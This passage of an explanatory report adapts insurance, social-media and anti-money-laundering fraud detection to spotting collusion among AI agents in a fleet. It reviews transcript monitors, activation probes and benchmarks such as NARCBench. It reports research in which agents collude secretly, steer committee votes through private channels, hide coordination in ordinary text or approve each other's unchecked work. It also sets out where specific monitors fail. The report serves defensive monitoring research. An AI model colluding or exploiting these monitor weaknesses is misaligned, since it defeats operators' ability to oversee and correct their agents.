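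Some systems keep a list of parties to ignore because they appear in so many claims. The Italian system excludes car-hire companies, utilities and public transport authorities, among others. Tumminello and colleagues argue against removing every such party, because a lawyer or doctor with thousands of claims may be the link between a fraud ring's accidents.

BiRank also cannot find a ring unless a chain of links connects it to a known fraud. Without one, every claim in the ring scores exactly 0, lower than the claim of an honest driver who happened to use the same garage as a fraudster. In practice a ring will usually share a broker or expert with somebody, but links through such busy parties carry very little suspicion, so the better a ring has avoided investigation, the lower its claims tend to score.

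### Building the network for a fleet

In a fleet, each agent's work on one task can replace the claim, and the things that several agents use can replace the parties.

| Insurance | Fleet of agents |
|---|---|
| Claim | One agent's run on one task |
| Policyholder | Account or credential that the agent used |
| Broker | Parent agent that assigned the work |
| Garage or expert | Shared file, tool or server |
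| Confirmed fraud | Confirmed incident of misbehaviour |

If an investigator confirms that one agent copied customer data to an unauthorized location, BiRank could rank other runs by how closely they connect to that agent's run through files, credentials and parent agents. These links remain in the logs after an agent has finished, so they can reveal a pattern that spans many short-lived agents.

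The operator can improve on the insurers' version in two ways. First, instructions in a shared file can reach only agents that read the file after the instructions were written, so the operator can leave out links to agents that read it only earlier. Second, the operator can give resources a starting value. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues gave none to parties, because in their data only claims could be fraudulent, but the original algorithm allows it. A stolen credential or a file containing hidden instructions could therefore be a source of suspicion before anyone has confirmed an incident.

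The operator should first check whether its fleet's incidents cluster. Fraudulent claims cluster partly because fraudsters work with people they trust, but agents may have no such reason to choose the same partners. Their incidents may instead be correlated failures caused by one harmful file or faulty prompt. BiRank could still help find the other affected agents. Honest agents on the same project also share files and a parent, so one incident could make the whole team look suspicious.

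If every agent uses the same server, that link doesn't help tell them apart. In a fleet of 300 agents connected only through one server, a single known offender would give each of the other 299 the same final score of about 0.003. Removing the server from the network would avoid this, but could hide a real channel, such as the package server in OpenAI's incident. Replacing the server with the individual files on it works better. If an offender wrote a file that only three other agents read, those three should score higher than the rest.

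A more basic problem is that a fleet may have almost no confirmed incidents for BiRank to start from. With one incident, BiRank can rank agents by their distance from it, but it will miss any group unconnected to it. With no incidents and no suspect resources, every score is 0. The operator could give small starting values to weaker evidence, such as an alert from a transcript monitor, but the monitor's mistakes would then affect the ranking. A handful of incidents is also too few to train a model like the insurers', which learned from hundreds or thousands of known frauds.

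As in procurement, the operator could investigate a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. If one run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, the operator would have to examine about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

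## Finding groups that act in step, as banks and platforms do

BiRank needs a confirmed fraud to start from. Facebook had none when it tried to remove fake Likes, because nobody can tell from a single Like whether the person meant it. Its engineers instead looked for accounts that liked the same Pages at about the same times, which is called lockstep detection.

### Lockstep on Facebook

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a group as acting in lockstep, and therefore suspicious, if at least *n* accounts have all liked the same *m* Pages and their Likes of each Page fall within a window of a set length. Each Page has its own window, so the group could like one Page in January and another in July and still meet the definition. A looser version lets each account miss a few of the Pages.

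Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but suppose they are 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week. A spammer with 1,000 accounts can have all of them like the same four Pages. After that, at most 19 of those accounts can like any further Page in the same week without completing a suspicious group. A limit on individual accounts could not be this strict, because many honest people like five Pages.

Checking every combination of accounts and Pages would take too long, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes and grows a group around each one, shifting the time windows and swapping Pages to take in more accounts. Beutel and colleagues ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes. When they planted attacks in artificial data, a single run found nearly all the large ones but often missed those that only just met the limits.

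They also investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013, and found deceit behind all 22. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if one in eight of the groups CopyCatch caught were innocent, a random 22 would include no innocent groups about 5% of the time. Only five of the 22 groups relied on fake accounts. In 13, malicious browser extensions had generated the Likes, so many of the account holders were probably victims. Facebook still removed some of their recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month.

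CopyCatch works only for actions that an account can take once per target. SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, also covers repeated actions such as logins and photo uploads. It records each action as an account, a time and an object, which can be the Page involved or the network address the action came from. Actions by two accounts match if they have the same object and happen within, for example, an hour of each other. The system then calculates

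similarity = matched actions ÷ all distinct actions by the two accounts

If two accounts each take 10 actions in a week and 8 of them match, the accounts have 12 distinct actions between them and their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs with a high enough similarity and puts accounts connected by a chain of links into the same group.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples from five kinds of activity and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts in each sample were malicious. Where Facebook already had other defences, they had missed more than 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught.

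The precision figure applies only to large groups, and SynchroTrap's recall is unknown. SynchroTrap discarded groups below a cut-off of 200 accounts because the security team had found that almost all accounts in larger groups were malicious.

Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act in step to save money, because they run many accounts from a few machines and their customers pay for a set number of followers by a set date. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) generalised the approach to link accounts through any behavioural trace they share.

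### Searching for dense groups

Dense-subgraph search does not need a time window or a minimum group size. It looks for the group with the most links for its size. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, measure this as

density = total weight of the links inside the group ÷ number of members

A group's members include both the accounts and their targets, such as the products they review. Dividing by the number of possible links would not work, because a group of one account and the one product it reviewed would get the highest possible score.

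To find a dense group, the algorithm starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the member whose links have the lowest total weight. It records the density after each step and returns the densest group found. Suppose accounts A, B, C and D have each reviewed products 1, 2 and 3. A has also reviewed product 4, E has reviewed products 1 and 4, and F has reviewed only product 4. Every link has a weight of 1.

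| Removed | Links left | Members left | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 1.60 |
| Account F | 15 | 9 | 1.67 |
| Account E | 13 | 8 | 1.63 |
| Product 4 | 12 | 7 | 1.71 |
| Account A | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |

The density keeps falling after this, so the algorithm returns accounts A to D and products 1 to 3. It has to continue to the end because the density can dip and then rise again, as it does here when E is removed. The group it returns is not always the densest, but Hooi and colleagues prove that it is at least half as dense as the densest one.

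Popular products cause trouble if every link counts equally, since thousands of honest customers may review the same best-sellers. FRAUDAR therefore gives each link a weight of

weight = 1 ÷ log(number of links to the target + 5)

With natural logarithms, a review of a product that has 10 reviews counts 0.37, and a review of one that has 10,000 counts 0.11.

The weights also prevent a ring from hiding behind ordinary-looking activity, a tactic Hooi and colleagues call camouflage. If A reviews 1,000 best-sellers, the links between A and the ring's own products keep their weights, so the ring is as dense as before. If the weights depended on how many reviews an account had written, A could reduce the weight of its suspicious links by adding honest ones.

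Because no group can be more than twice as dense as the one FRAUDAR returns, there is a limit to how much fraud it can miss:

largest number of hidden links = 2 × (accounts + targets) × density found × log(accounts ÷ *λ* + 5)

Here *λ* is the smallest share of any target's links that come from the ring. Suppose the densest group FRAUDAR finds has a density of 0.2, and a ring uses 50 accounts to promote 200 products, supplying at least half the reviews of each. The ring can hide at most 2 × 250 × 0.2 × log(105), or about 465 fake reviews, which is an average of two or three per product. In TripAdvisor data, a ring with 50 accounts and between 100 and 1,000 targets would have to make fewer than 2% of its possible links to have any chance of escaping detection.

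The limit is much looser in a network that contains dense honest groups. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUDAR is unlikely to find a ring much less dense than the densest honest group.

The researchers ran FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009. It picked out a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of all possible follows between the two sets existed. The researchers then examined 125 accounts of each kind without knowing which ones FRAUDAR had picked. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar follower counts. Fraud was more common in the group FRAUDAR found, but many of the group's accounts showed no sign of wrongdoing.

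### Following money through mule accounts

The accounts in a money laundering network may do different jobs, so a search for accounts that behave alike can miss them. Some collect money, some pass it on and others scatter it. In a "fan-in", many accounts pay one, and in a "fan-out", one pays many. In a "scatter-gather", launderers split the money among many mules, who all forward it to the same account. In a "cycle", the money returns to where it started. Launderers also split large sums into payments below the size that banks must report, which is known as smurfing.

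The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran two experiments to test whether a wider view of payments helps detect these patterns. Both used synthetic data, so the researchers knew which accounts were illicit.

In 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a collaboration with the Bank of England, simulated a year of payments in one country. The data contained 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were illicit. Each bank had full data on its own customers, while the payment system had data on transfers between all the banks but little about the people making them. The researchers trained models on seven types of scheme and held back the other three to test the models on unfamiliar schemes.

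| Who screened the accounts | Illicit accounts found, all schemes | Familiar schemes | New schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Each model flagged 1% of accounts, roughly the share that was illicit, so about half the flags in the bottom row were correct. The wider view helped most with schemes spread across many accounts and banks, doubling accuracy for some of them. It added little for schemes that involved few accounts or relied on cash.

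Hertha also tested a method that received no known cases and looked for unusual accounts. It found 6% of the illicit accounts, compared with 39% for a model trained on past cases, and between 92% and 95% of its alarms were wrong. Even for new types of scheme, the trained model found 31% and the other method 5%. These results raise serious doubts about monitoring a fleet without confirmed incidents. However, the method was an isolation forest, which picks out accounts that are easy to separate from the rest and does not search for groups acting in step. The result therefore does not show that SynchroTrap or FRAUDAR would have done as badly.

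An earlier experiment, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), reported much larger gains. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies using 29 institutions in six countries. When each institution applied fixed rules separately, they found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network, which scores each account using information about the accounts linked to it, found about 80% when given data from all six countries.

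Only part of this gain came from combining the data. Machine-learning models that used one institution's data already found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. Hertha's smaller improvement is a better guide to how much the extra information helps, because Hertha used the same kind of model with and without it. Aurora's task was also easier in some ways, since every laundering scheme lasted 14 days or less, no data were missing, and criminals did not change their methods.

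### Results on real bank data

Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, tested a graph neural network on five years of Indian bank records covering 94,063 accounts, 2,488 of which investigators had confirmed as mules. The network linked accounts through the people they paid and the addresses and postcodes they shared. For each mule, the researchers used only data from at least one day before the bank flagged the account, so the model could not learn from the investigation itself.

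The model had a recall of about 90%, a precision of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on accounts outside its training data. In a test set with about 370 mules, it found 115 more than the best decision-tree model. But two of the tree models were more accurate in their first hundred alerts, so a bank that can investigate only a hundred accounts would do better with one of those.

The precision depends on mules making up 2.6% of the accounts. If they made up 0.1% and the error rates stayed the same, only about 15% of alarms would be correct. The researchers also split the accounts at random, so members of one mule network may have appeared in both the training and test data. As with bid rigging, a model may do worse on a network that was not in its training data.

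Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, argue that labels for laundering are too scarce and subjective to train on. Their method builds a small group around each account and then scores the groups by how unusual they look. It measures the strength of a link between two accounts as

link strength = amount ÷ total the sender sent + amount ÷ total the receiver received

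If a mule sends 900 of its 1,000 euros to a company that receives a million, the strength of the link between them is 0.9 + 0.0009, so routing money through a busy account does not hide the link. An account can also belong to several groups, because one mule may serve several rings.

They report better results than earlier methods on data from a real bank, where 600 of 385,100 accounts were anomalous. The task is hard even for a very good detector, because if the bank investigated the highest-scoring 1% of accounts, at most 16% of them could be anomalous.

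Other recent results come from synthetic data. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) found that more than half the alerts from two established methods, FlowScope and AutoAudit, were false. When the researchers fed scores for smurfing patterns into decision trees, about 70% of alerts were correct for most patterns. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites graph models that account for timing and have F1 scores of up to 0.76. F1 combines precision and recall, so a model with 76% for both would score 0.76.

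It is unclear how much of this carries over to daily use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) notes that decision-tree methods still dominate deployed systems, and that researchers rarely publish how many useful cases those systems give analysts.

### Applying the methods to agents

An operator can apply SynchroTrap's matching rule to its own logs if each entry records the agent, the time and the resource the agent accessed. Three kinds of shared activity are worth looking for.

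| Signal | Possible coordination | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents open an unusual resource at once | One agent told the others about it | A scheduled job, or an error message that names the resource |
| A burst of writes to one location, then reads by other agents | The agents are using it to exchange messages | Retries after failed requests, or a cache refilling after an outage |
| Agents with different tasks suddenly pursue the same new goal | An instruction spread from one agent to the others | A changed prompt, a model update or an outage that they all try to fix |

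Lockstep detection worked on Facebook because honest people behave differently from one another. Cao and colleagues compared 450 spam accounts with 450 ordinary ones and found that the ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many network addresses. Copies of one model with similar prompts may behave much more like the spam accounts, even without coordinating. An operator would need to know how often isolated copies act in step before treating synchrony as suspicious.

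Group size also differs, because a spammer needs hundreds of accounts for fake Likes to have much effect, while two agents may be enough to get insecure code approved. A minimum group size of 200 would miss them, and a search for the densest group could too. If every link has a weight of 1, five colluding agents that all use the same three files have 15 links among 8 agents and files, a density of 1.9. An honest team of 20 agents that all use the same 30 files has 600 links among 50 agents and files, a density of 12, so the algorithm would return the honest team. The operator could reduce this problem by removing links that the agents' tasks explain before searching.

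Agents could also move stolen data much as mules move money. One agent might split a customer list among ten others, each sending its part to the same outside address. Banks can look for accounts that pay out nearly everything they receive, but a similar check wouldn't work for data, because an agent can pass on a file and still keep it. The operator would have to follow the content, for example by searching outgoing messages for pieces of the list.

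### Forty agents in an unused directory

Suppose that 40 agents in a fleet of 5,000 open the same unused directory within ten minutes. An operator might first ask whether this could be chance. Imagine that the fleet has 100,000 little-used directories, and that each gets an average of 0.01 visits in any ten-minute window. A day has 144 such windows. If agents acted independently, the number of times per day that *k* agents would open the same directory in the same window is about

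100,000 × 144 × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ *k*!

This gives two or three groups of three agents a day and about two groups of four a year. A group of 40 would essentially never occur by chance, so the agents' visits almost certainly have a common cause.

The operator then checks for scheduled jobs, shared parent agents and recent errors. It finds that a tool failed for 60 agents just before the visits, and that the error message named the directory as a place to look for a backup.

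| | Opened the directory | Did not open it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failed | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Tool did not fail | 4 | 4,936 | 4,940 |
| Total | 40 | 4,960 | 5,000 |

Of the agents that saw the error, 60% opened the directory, compared with 0.08% of the others. The outage is a good explanation for those 36 agents, and the operator can test it by showing the same error to isolated copies. But if the operator closes the alert at this point, it will overlook the four agents that opened the directory without seeing the error. They need a separate explanation, because chance would produce a group of four in some directory only about twice a year.

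Suppose the logs show that one of the four agents wrote a file to the directory and the other three read it within a minute, although they have different parent agents and unrelated tasks. Rerunning those three without the file would show whether it changed their behaviour. Even if it did, the file could contain either a plan to collude or a mistaken warning that the outage had spread, so someone has to read it.

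## Reading agents' messages and internal states

An operator can keep and read every message its agents write and, if it runs the models itself, can record their activations too. Most fraud investigators have less access to suspects' communications. Members of a cartel often talk in person, and a competition authority usually sees their emails only after it has opened a case.

Investigators can have every message and still not understand them. *Transect* (2026) examined an evaluation in which 131 agent sessions accessed shared files 922 times. Fixed rules identified the likely purpose of 150 accesses and an AI judge did the same for another 214, leaving 558 unclear.

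### Transcript monitors

A typical transcript monitor has an AI model read the agents' messages and judge whether any of them are secretly coordinating. The model's judgement depends heavily on how much the operator tells it about what to look for. Rose, Cullen and colleagues measured this with simulated blackjack games in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). In half the games, two of the four players were a secret team. One tracked the cards and used ordinary table talk to tell the other when to raise its bets. Two AI judges then read the table talk from 20 games with a team and 20 without.

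| What the judge received | Qwen3-32B: team games flagged | Qwen3-32B: honest games flagged | Claude Sonnet 5: team games flagged | Claude Sonnet 5: honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to look for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the threat | 3 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Examples of collusion in a different task | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

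Sonnet made no mistakes once it had seen examples of the same kind of cheating, but an operator can supply examples only of known schemes. The last row is the closest to the case of an unforeseen scheme, and there the better judge caught about half the teams.

Agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor may miss collusion even if it reads every message. A group may also simply never state its aim in public. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence favoured one option. In 1,000 episodes, some agents received private instructions to steer the group towards the weaker option without being noticed. When there were at least two such agents, they also had a private channel that the monitor could not see. In 57% of these attempts, none of the instructed agents argued publicly for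 the weaker option before the vote.

To find out how much the agents' public positions could reveal, the researchers labelled which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 5% of the attempts. In a second task, where agents reviewed code that contained hidden flaws, it caught 36%.

This classifier is not quite an upper bound for monitors that read the public record, although Mohsin and Rahman use it as one. An AI judge that read the full messages caught 25% of the committee attempts, so the wording seems to contain evidence that the positions alone do not. A stronger judge might catch more, since the study did not try the largest commercial models. The silent attempts were also less dangerous than their number suggests, because they made up only 19% of the successful attempts.

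### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers record a model's activations at a fixed point, often the last word or word fragment of each message. They label each set of activations "colluder" or "honest". A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

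Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. An agent with activations of 2 and −1 would score 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. In Qwen3-32B, each layer has 5,120 activations at every point in the text.

A fleet monitor must then combine the scores of several agents. Rose and colleagues compared five ways to do this. Suppose four agents score 2.4, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.4. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0. It works best if exactly two agents are colluding. The Asymmetry Probe is a second classifier trained on the average and spread of the scores. Sorted Concatenation trains a classifier on the agents' full activations, ordered from the most to the least suspicious agent. Activation Alignment does not use the scores and instead measures how similar the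 agents' activations are to one another.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested these methods on their benchmark, NARCBench. They trained the probes on committee discussions in 17 fields, such as medicine and hiring, in which two of the four agents colluded. Of the 50 collusion runs, they used only the 36 in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. They then tested the probes on committees in fields left out of training, on the blackjack games, and on six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best of the five methods.

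| Model | Committees in new fields | Other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The blackjack results are impressive because the probes were not trained on that kind of collusion and text monitors did poorly on it. But the upper figures overstate how well the probes would work in practice, since an operator would not know in advance which method to use. For example, Activation Alignment was the best method on blackjack for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

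Performance on the other tasks was also weaker than the AUROC suggests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups. The false-positive rate is itself uncertain because it was measured on only 36 honest runs. A detector that wrongly flagged 8% of honest groups would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 36.

Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. The best AUROC on the other tasks fell from 0.88 when two of four Qwen3-32B agents colluded to 0.64 when two of eight did. An operator with hundreds of agents should therefore not expect detection to work as well as it did with four.

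All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. To test their methods on collusion that arises without instructions, the researchers borrowed a setting from Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents approve or reject each other's work. A software bug prevented the agents from sending each other enough of the work to check it properly, but they sometimes approved it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

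Text monitors would also have found little evidence, because the agents wrote openly about colluding in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The other rounds may not have involved deliberate collusion, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agents may simply have judged badly. Mohsin and Rahman found the opposite in episodes released by Shi and colleagues. Their probe performed at chance, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

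### Distance from normal activations

Probes need examples of collusion to learn from. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, avoid this by learning what normal agents look like. Their detector, AcMAS, averages the activations of agents that are known to be behaving normally, then measures how far each new agent is from that average:

divergence = 1 − cosine similarity between the agent's activations and the normal average

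Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An agent with a similarity of 0.85 has a divergence of 0.15, which is above the threshold of 0.12 that worked best in the tests.

Researchers tested AcMAS by planting false information in some agents' prompts, tool results or memories and letting it spread to other agents. AcMAS had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 and false-positive rates of 4% to 7%. Its accuracy stayed above 97% in groups of 8 to 80 agents. It needed only about 50 examples of normal behaviour and added 0.22% to the models' running time.

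AcMAS also worked well when agents acted at their own pace, as most agents in a fleet do. On one set of questions, its F1 was 0.95 when the agents took turns and 0.94 when they did not. The F1 of G-Safeguard, a detector that models the messages between agents as a network, fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

However, these attacks targeted individual agents and then spread through the group. They were not plans that agents made together. An agent's activations may also be unusual for innocent reasons. Xu and colleagues found that performance dropped on an unfamiliar kind of task until they added normal examples of it, so an operator would have to update the average whenever the fleet's work changed.

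### Comparing pairs of agents

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, look for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. Their method, J-PACT, also needs no examples of collusion. It uses a recent technique that translates activations into words the model is inclined to say, even if it never writes them. J-PACT calculates how much of each agent's activity each word accounts for, and compares the agents in pairs:

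overlap = √(word's share for one agent × its share for the other)

contrast = overlap within the pair − average overlap between a member of the pair and an outsider

Suppose "conceal" accounts for 9% of agent A's activity, 4% of B's, and 1% each of C's and D's. The overlap between A and B is √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. Their overlaps with C and D are 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, an average of 0.025, so the contrast is 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035. If the task had brought the word up equally for all four agents, the contrast would be 0. J-PACT counts negative contrasts as 0, averages the results over words, layers and messages, and picks the pair with the highest score.

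The table compares its average AUROC on four models with that of NARCBench's trained probes.

| Method | Committees in new fields | Other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

J-PACT detects collusion better when it is given more of a conversation. On the committees, its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it picked out one pair of agents in each committee run it flagged. In 99% of those runs, the pair was either the two colluders or the two honest agents, compared with 33% by chance. J-PACT cannot tell these two pairs apart in a group of four, because each can be compared only with the other.

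J-PACT assumes that honest agents all do the same job, but the other tasks, on which it failed, gave agents different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers. Two honest reviewers may share concepts that the developer lacks, and so look like a colluding pair. A fleet of planners, workers and judges would have the same problem unless the operator compared only agents in the same role. J-PACT also requires the agents to run on the same model.

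*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a different detector, which needs no examples, on bidding agents in simulated auctions. The detector still worked when the bidders used different models, but less well, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.993 when they shared a model. With up to 100 bidders on the same model, the AUROC stayed at or above 0.917.

Molinari and Bettineschi also looked at which words appeared in the colluders' activations just before they replied. Words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 colluders, but for only 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. This is suggestive, but the prompts differed between the two conditions. An agent that has just read an instruction to conceal something may have "conceal" in its activations whether or not it intends to comply.

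### When the vote gives the answer away

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether monitors detect collusion itself or only something that accompanies it, such as its outcome. If a researcher counts an attempt as collusion only when every colluder votes for the target, a monitor that can see the votes can score well without detecting any coordination, a problem called outcome leakage.

After the vote, a rule that flagged any committee in which someone voted for the target had an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote it could detect nothing. The AUROC of each of the two AI judges tested fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Scoring every attempt before the vote, including those that fail, fixes this problem, and the paper's other results use this method.

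They say NARCBench also scored its committees after the vote. Its latest version says in one place that the activations came from the earlier discussion and in another that they came from the final vote.

### Agents that refused

The instruction to collude is another misleading clue. In the tests of NARCBench's probes and AcMAS, every guilty agent had received a harmful instruction or false information, and no innocent agent had. A detector could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction or false information, even if it could not tell whether the agent acted on it. Insurers' models can similarly learn to predict investigations instead of fraud.

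Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to follow it. These agents refused in the private channel. Other innocent groups coordinated privately for an honest purpose, openly preferred the target option, or faced open pressure to choose it because of its cost.

A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS's detection step because its code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of agents with no special instruction.

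Colluders were easy to tell apart from ordinary agents. A classifier that used only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee reached an AUROC of 0.88. For telling colluders apart from refusers, its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance.

The researchers then trained a probe on examples that included refusers and the other innocent groups. This probe, their best, separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, and before the vote it caught 86% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the refusers' prompts contained the extra sentence about refusing, which the probe might have learned to recognise.

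To check this, they removed the instruction, the extra sentence and the private messages, and ran the model on the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. Similar tests on the code-review task and on two other models gave 0.75 to 0.80, so the instruction accounted for most but not all of the signal. Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the fall.

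Two other results support this. The probe flagged 59% of the colluders that neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. When the researchers ran it during the discussion, it usually raised an alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived.

A probe that detects instructions can still help when an attacker hijacks an agent, because the operator may not know that a harmful instruction exists. But an operator that already records its agents' prompts can search those prompts directly. An alarm from the probe also would not show that the agent did anything wrong.

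### Traces of the decision

To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instruction but told them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. They then trained a probe to separate clear cases of joining from refusals. Both groups had received the instruction, so the probe could not rely on it. On new scenarios, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated the original colluders from the refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.73 when the instruction was removed.

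As a monitor, this probe was much weaker than the one that mostly detected the instruction.

| Monitor, before the vote | Attempts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | What it mainly responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 86% | The instruction to collude |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | Agreement in private |
| Best AI judge | 25% | The wording of public messages |
| Probe trained like NARCBench's | 6% | Having a secret instruction of any kind |
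| Reader of public positions | 5% | What agents argue for |

The 45% came from the best of several versions, and recall did not improve when more agents joined. Most of that version's false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed to something honest. If collusion were rare, these rates would also mean many false alarms for each real case.

In another test, no prompt mentioned collusion. The researchers trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies, so that it learned the goal without any instruction, and a second copy on honest coordinators' replies. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The best probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe did so with 0.93. On messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, their AUROCs were still 0.99 and 0.89.

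This is good evidence that the probes can detect more than an instruction, but their alarms were less useful than their rankings. At the thresholds set in the earlier tests, the best probe flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21% of the groups that used the honest copy. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the hidden goal. The probes may also have been responding partly to the style of the colluders' replies.

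Finally, the researchers removed the pattern that the best probe detects from the colluders' activations while they were writing. This reduced the success rate of collusion attempts from 41% to 26%, while removing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the pattern to refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the probe mostly detects whether an agent has a collusive goal it has not rejected, rather than whether it has decided to act.

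### Searching for a group of unknown size

An operator rarely knows how many agents are colluding. A scan statistic, a method first used to find unusual regions on a map, can search for the most suspicious group of any size. For each possible group, Mohsin and Rahman calculate

scan statistic = (group's average score − everyone else's average score) ÷ √(1 ÷ group size + 1 ÷ number of other agents)

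Averages of a few scores vary more by chance than averages of many, and the square root adjusts for this. Suppose five agents have probe scores of 2.8 (A), 2.4 (B), 0.3 (C), 0.1 (D) and −0.1 (E). There are 30 groups of one to four agents. For each size, the group with the highest scores gives the largest result, so the monitor needs to check only four groups.

| Suspected group | Group's average | Others' average | Scan statistic |
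|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.80 | 0.68 | 1.90 |
| A, B | 2.60 | 0.10 | 2.74 |
| A, B, C | 1.83 | 0.00 | 2.01 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.40 | −0.10 | 1.34 |

The monitor names A and B as the suspects and raises an alarm if 2.74 is above its threshold. In the committee tests, when the scan used scores from the best probe, it identified the exact colluding group. Since that probe mainly detects the instruction, the scan mostly found the agents that had received it. For raising alarms, taking the highest individual score worked better, catching 86% of attempts compared with 76% for the scan.

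The formula can fail badly in a large fleet. Suppose 300 innocent agents have scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top half will average about 0.8 and the bottom half about −0.8, so the scan statistic for the top half is 1.6 ÷ √(1/150 + 1/150), or about 14. Two colluders that each score 5 would have a statistic of only about 7, so the scan would flag a large group of mostly innocent agents instead. Scanning small teams separately would avoid this, and the researchers tested the scan only on committees of three to eight agents.

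### Who has access

Most companies rent their models over the internet and receive only the text output, so they cannot use the probes or activation detectors described here. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* points out that developers can see the activations of their own models, as can anyone who runs a downloadable, open-weight model.

| Who wants to monitor | Messages | Activations |
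|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | Yes | Yes |
| Company running an open-weight model | Yes | Yes |
| Company renting a model | Yes | No |
| Provider that rents out the model | Those that its model reads or writes | Yes |
| Marketplace where agents from several companies meet | Those sent through it | No |

A provider could run probes for its customers, but it may not know which instances work together or what their operators have approved. The operator knows both but cannot see the activations. The provider could therefore return a probe score with each response and let the operator combine the scores across its fleet. If the fleet used models from several providers, each model would need its own probe, and the operator would have to put the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

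## Setting alarm thresholds when collusion is rare

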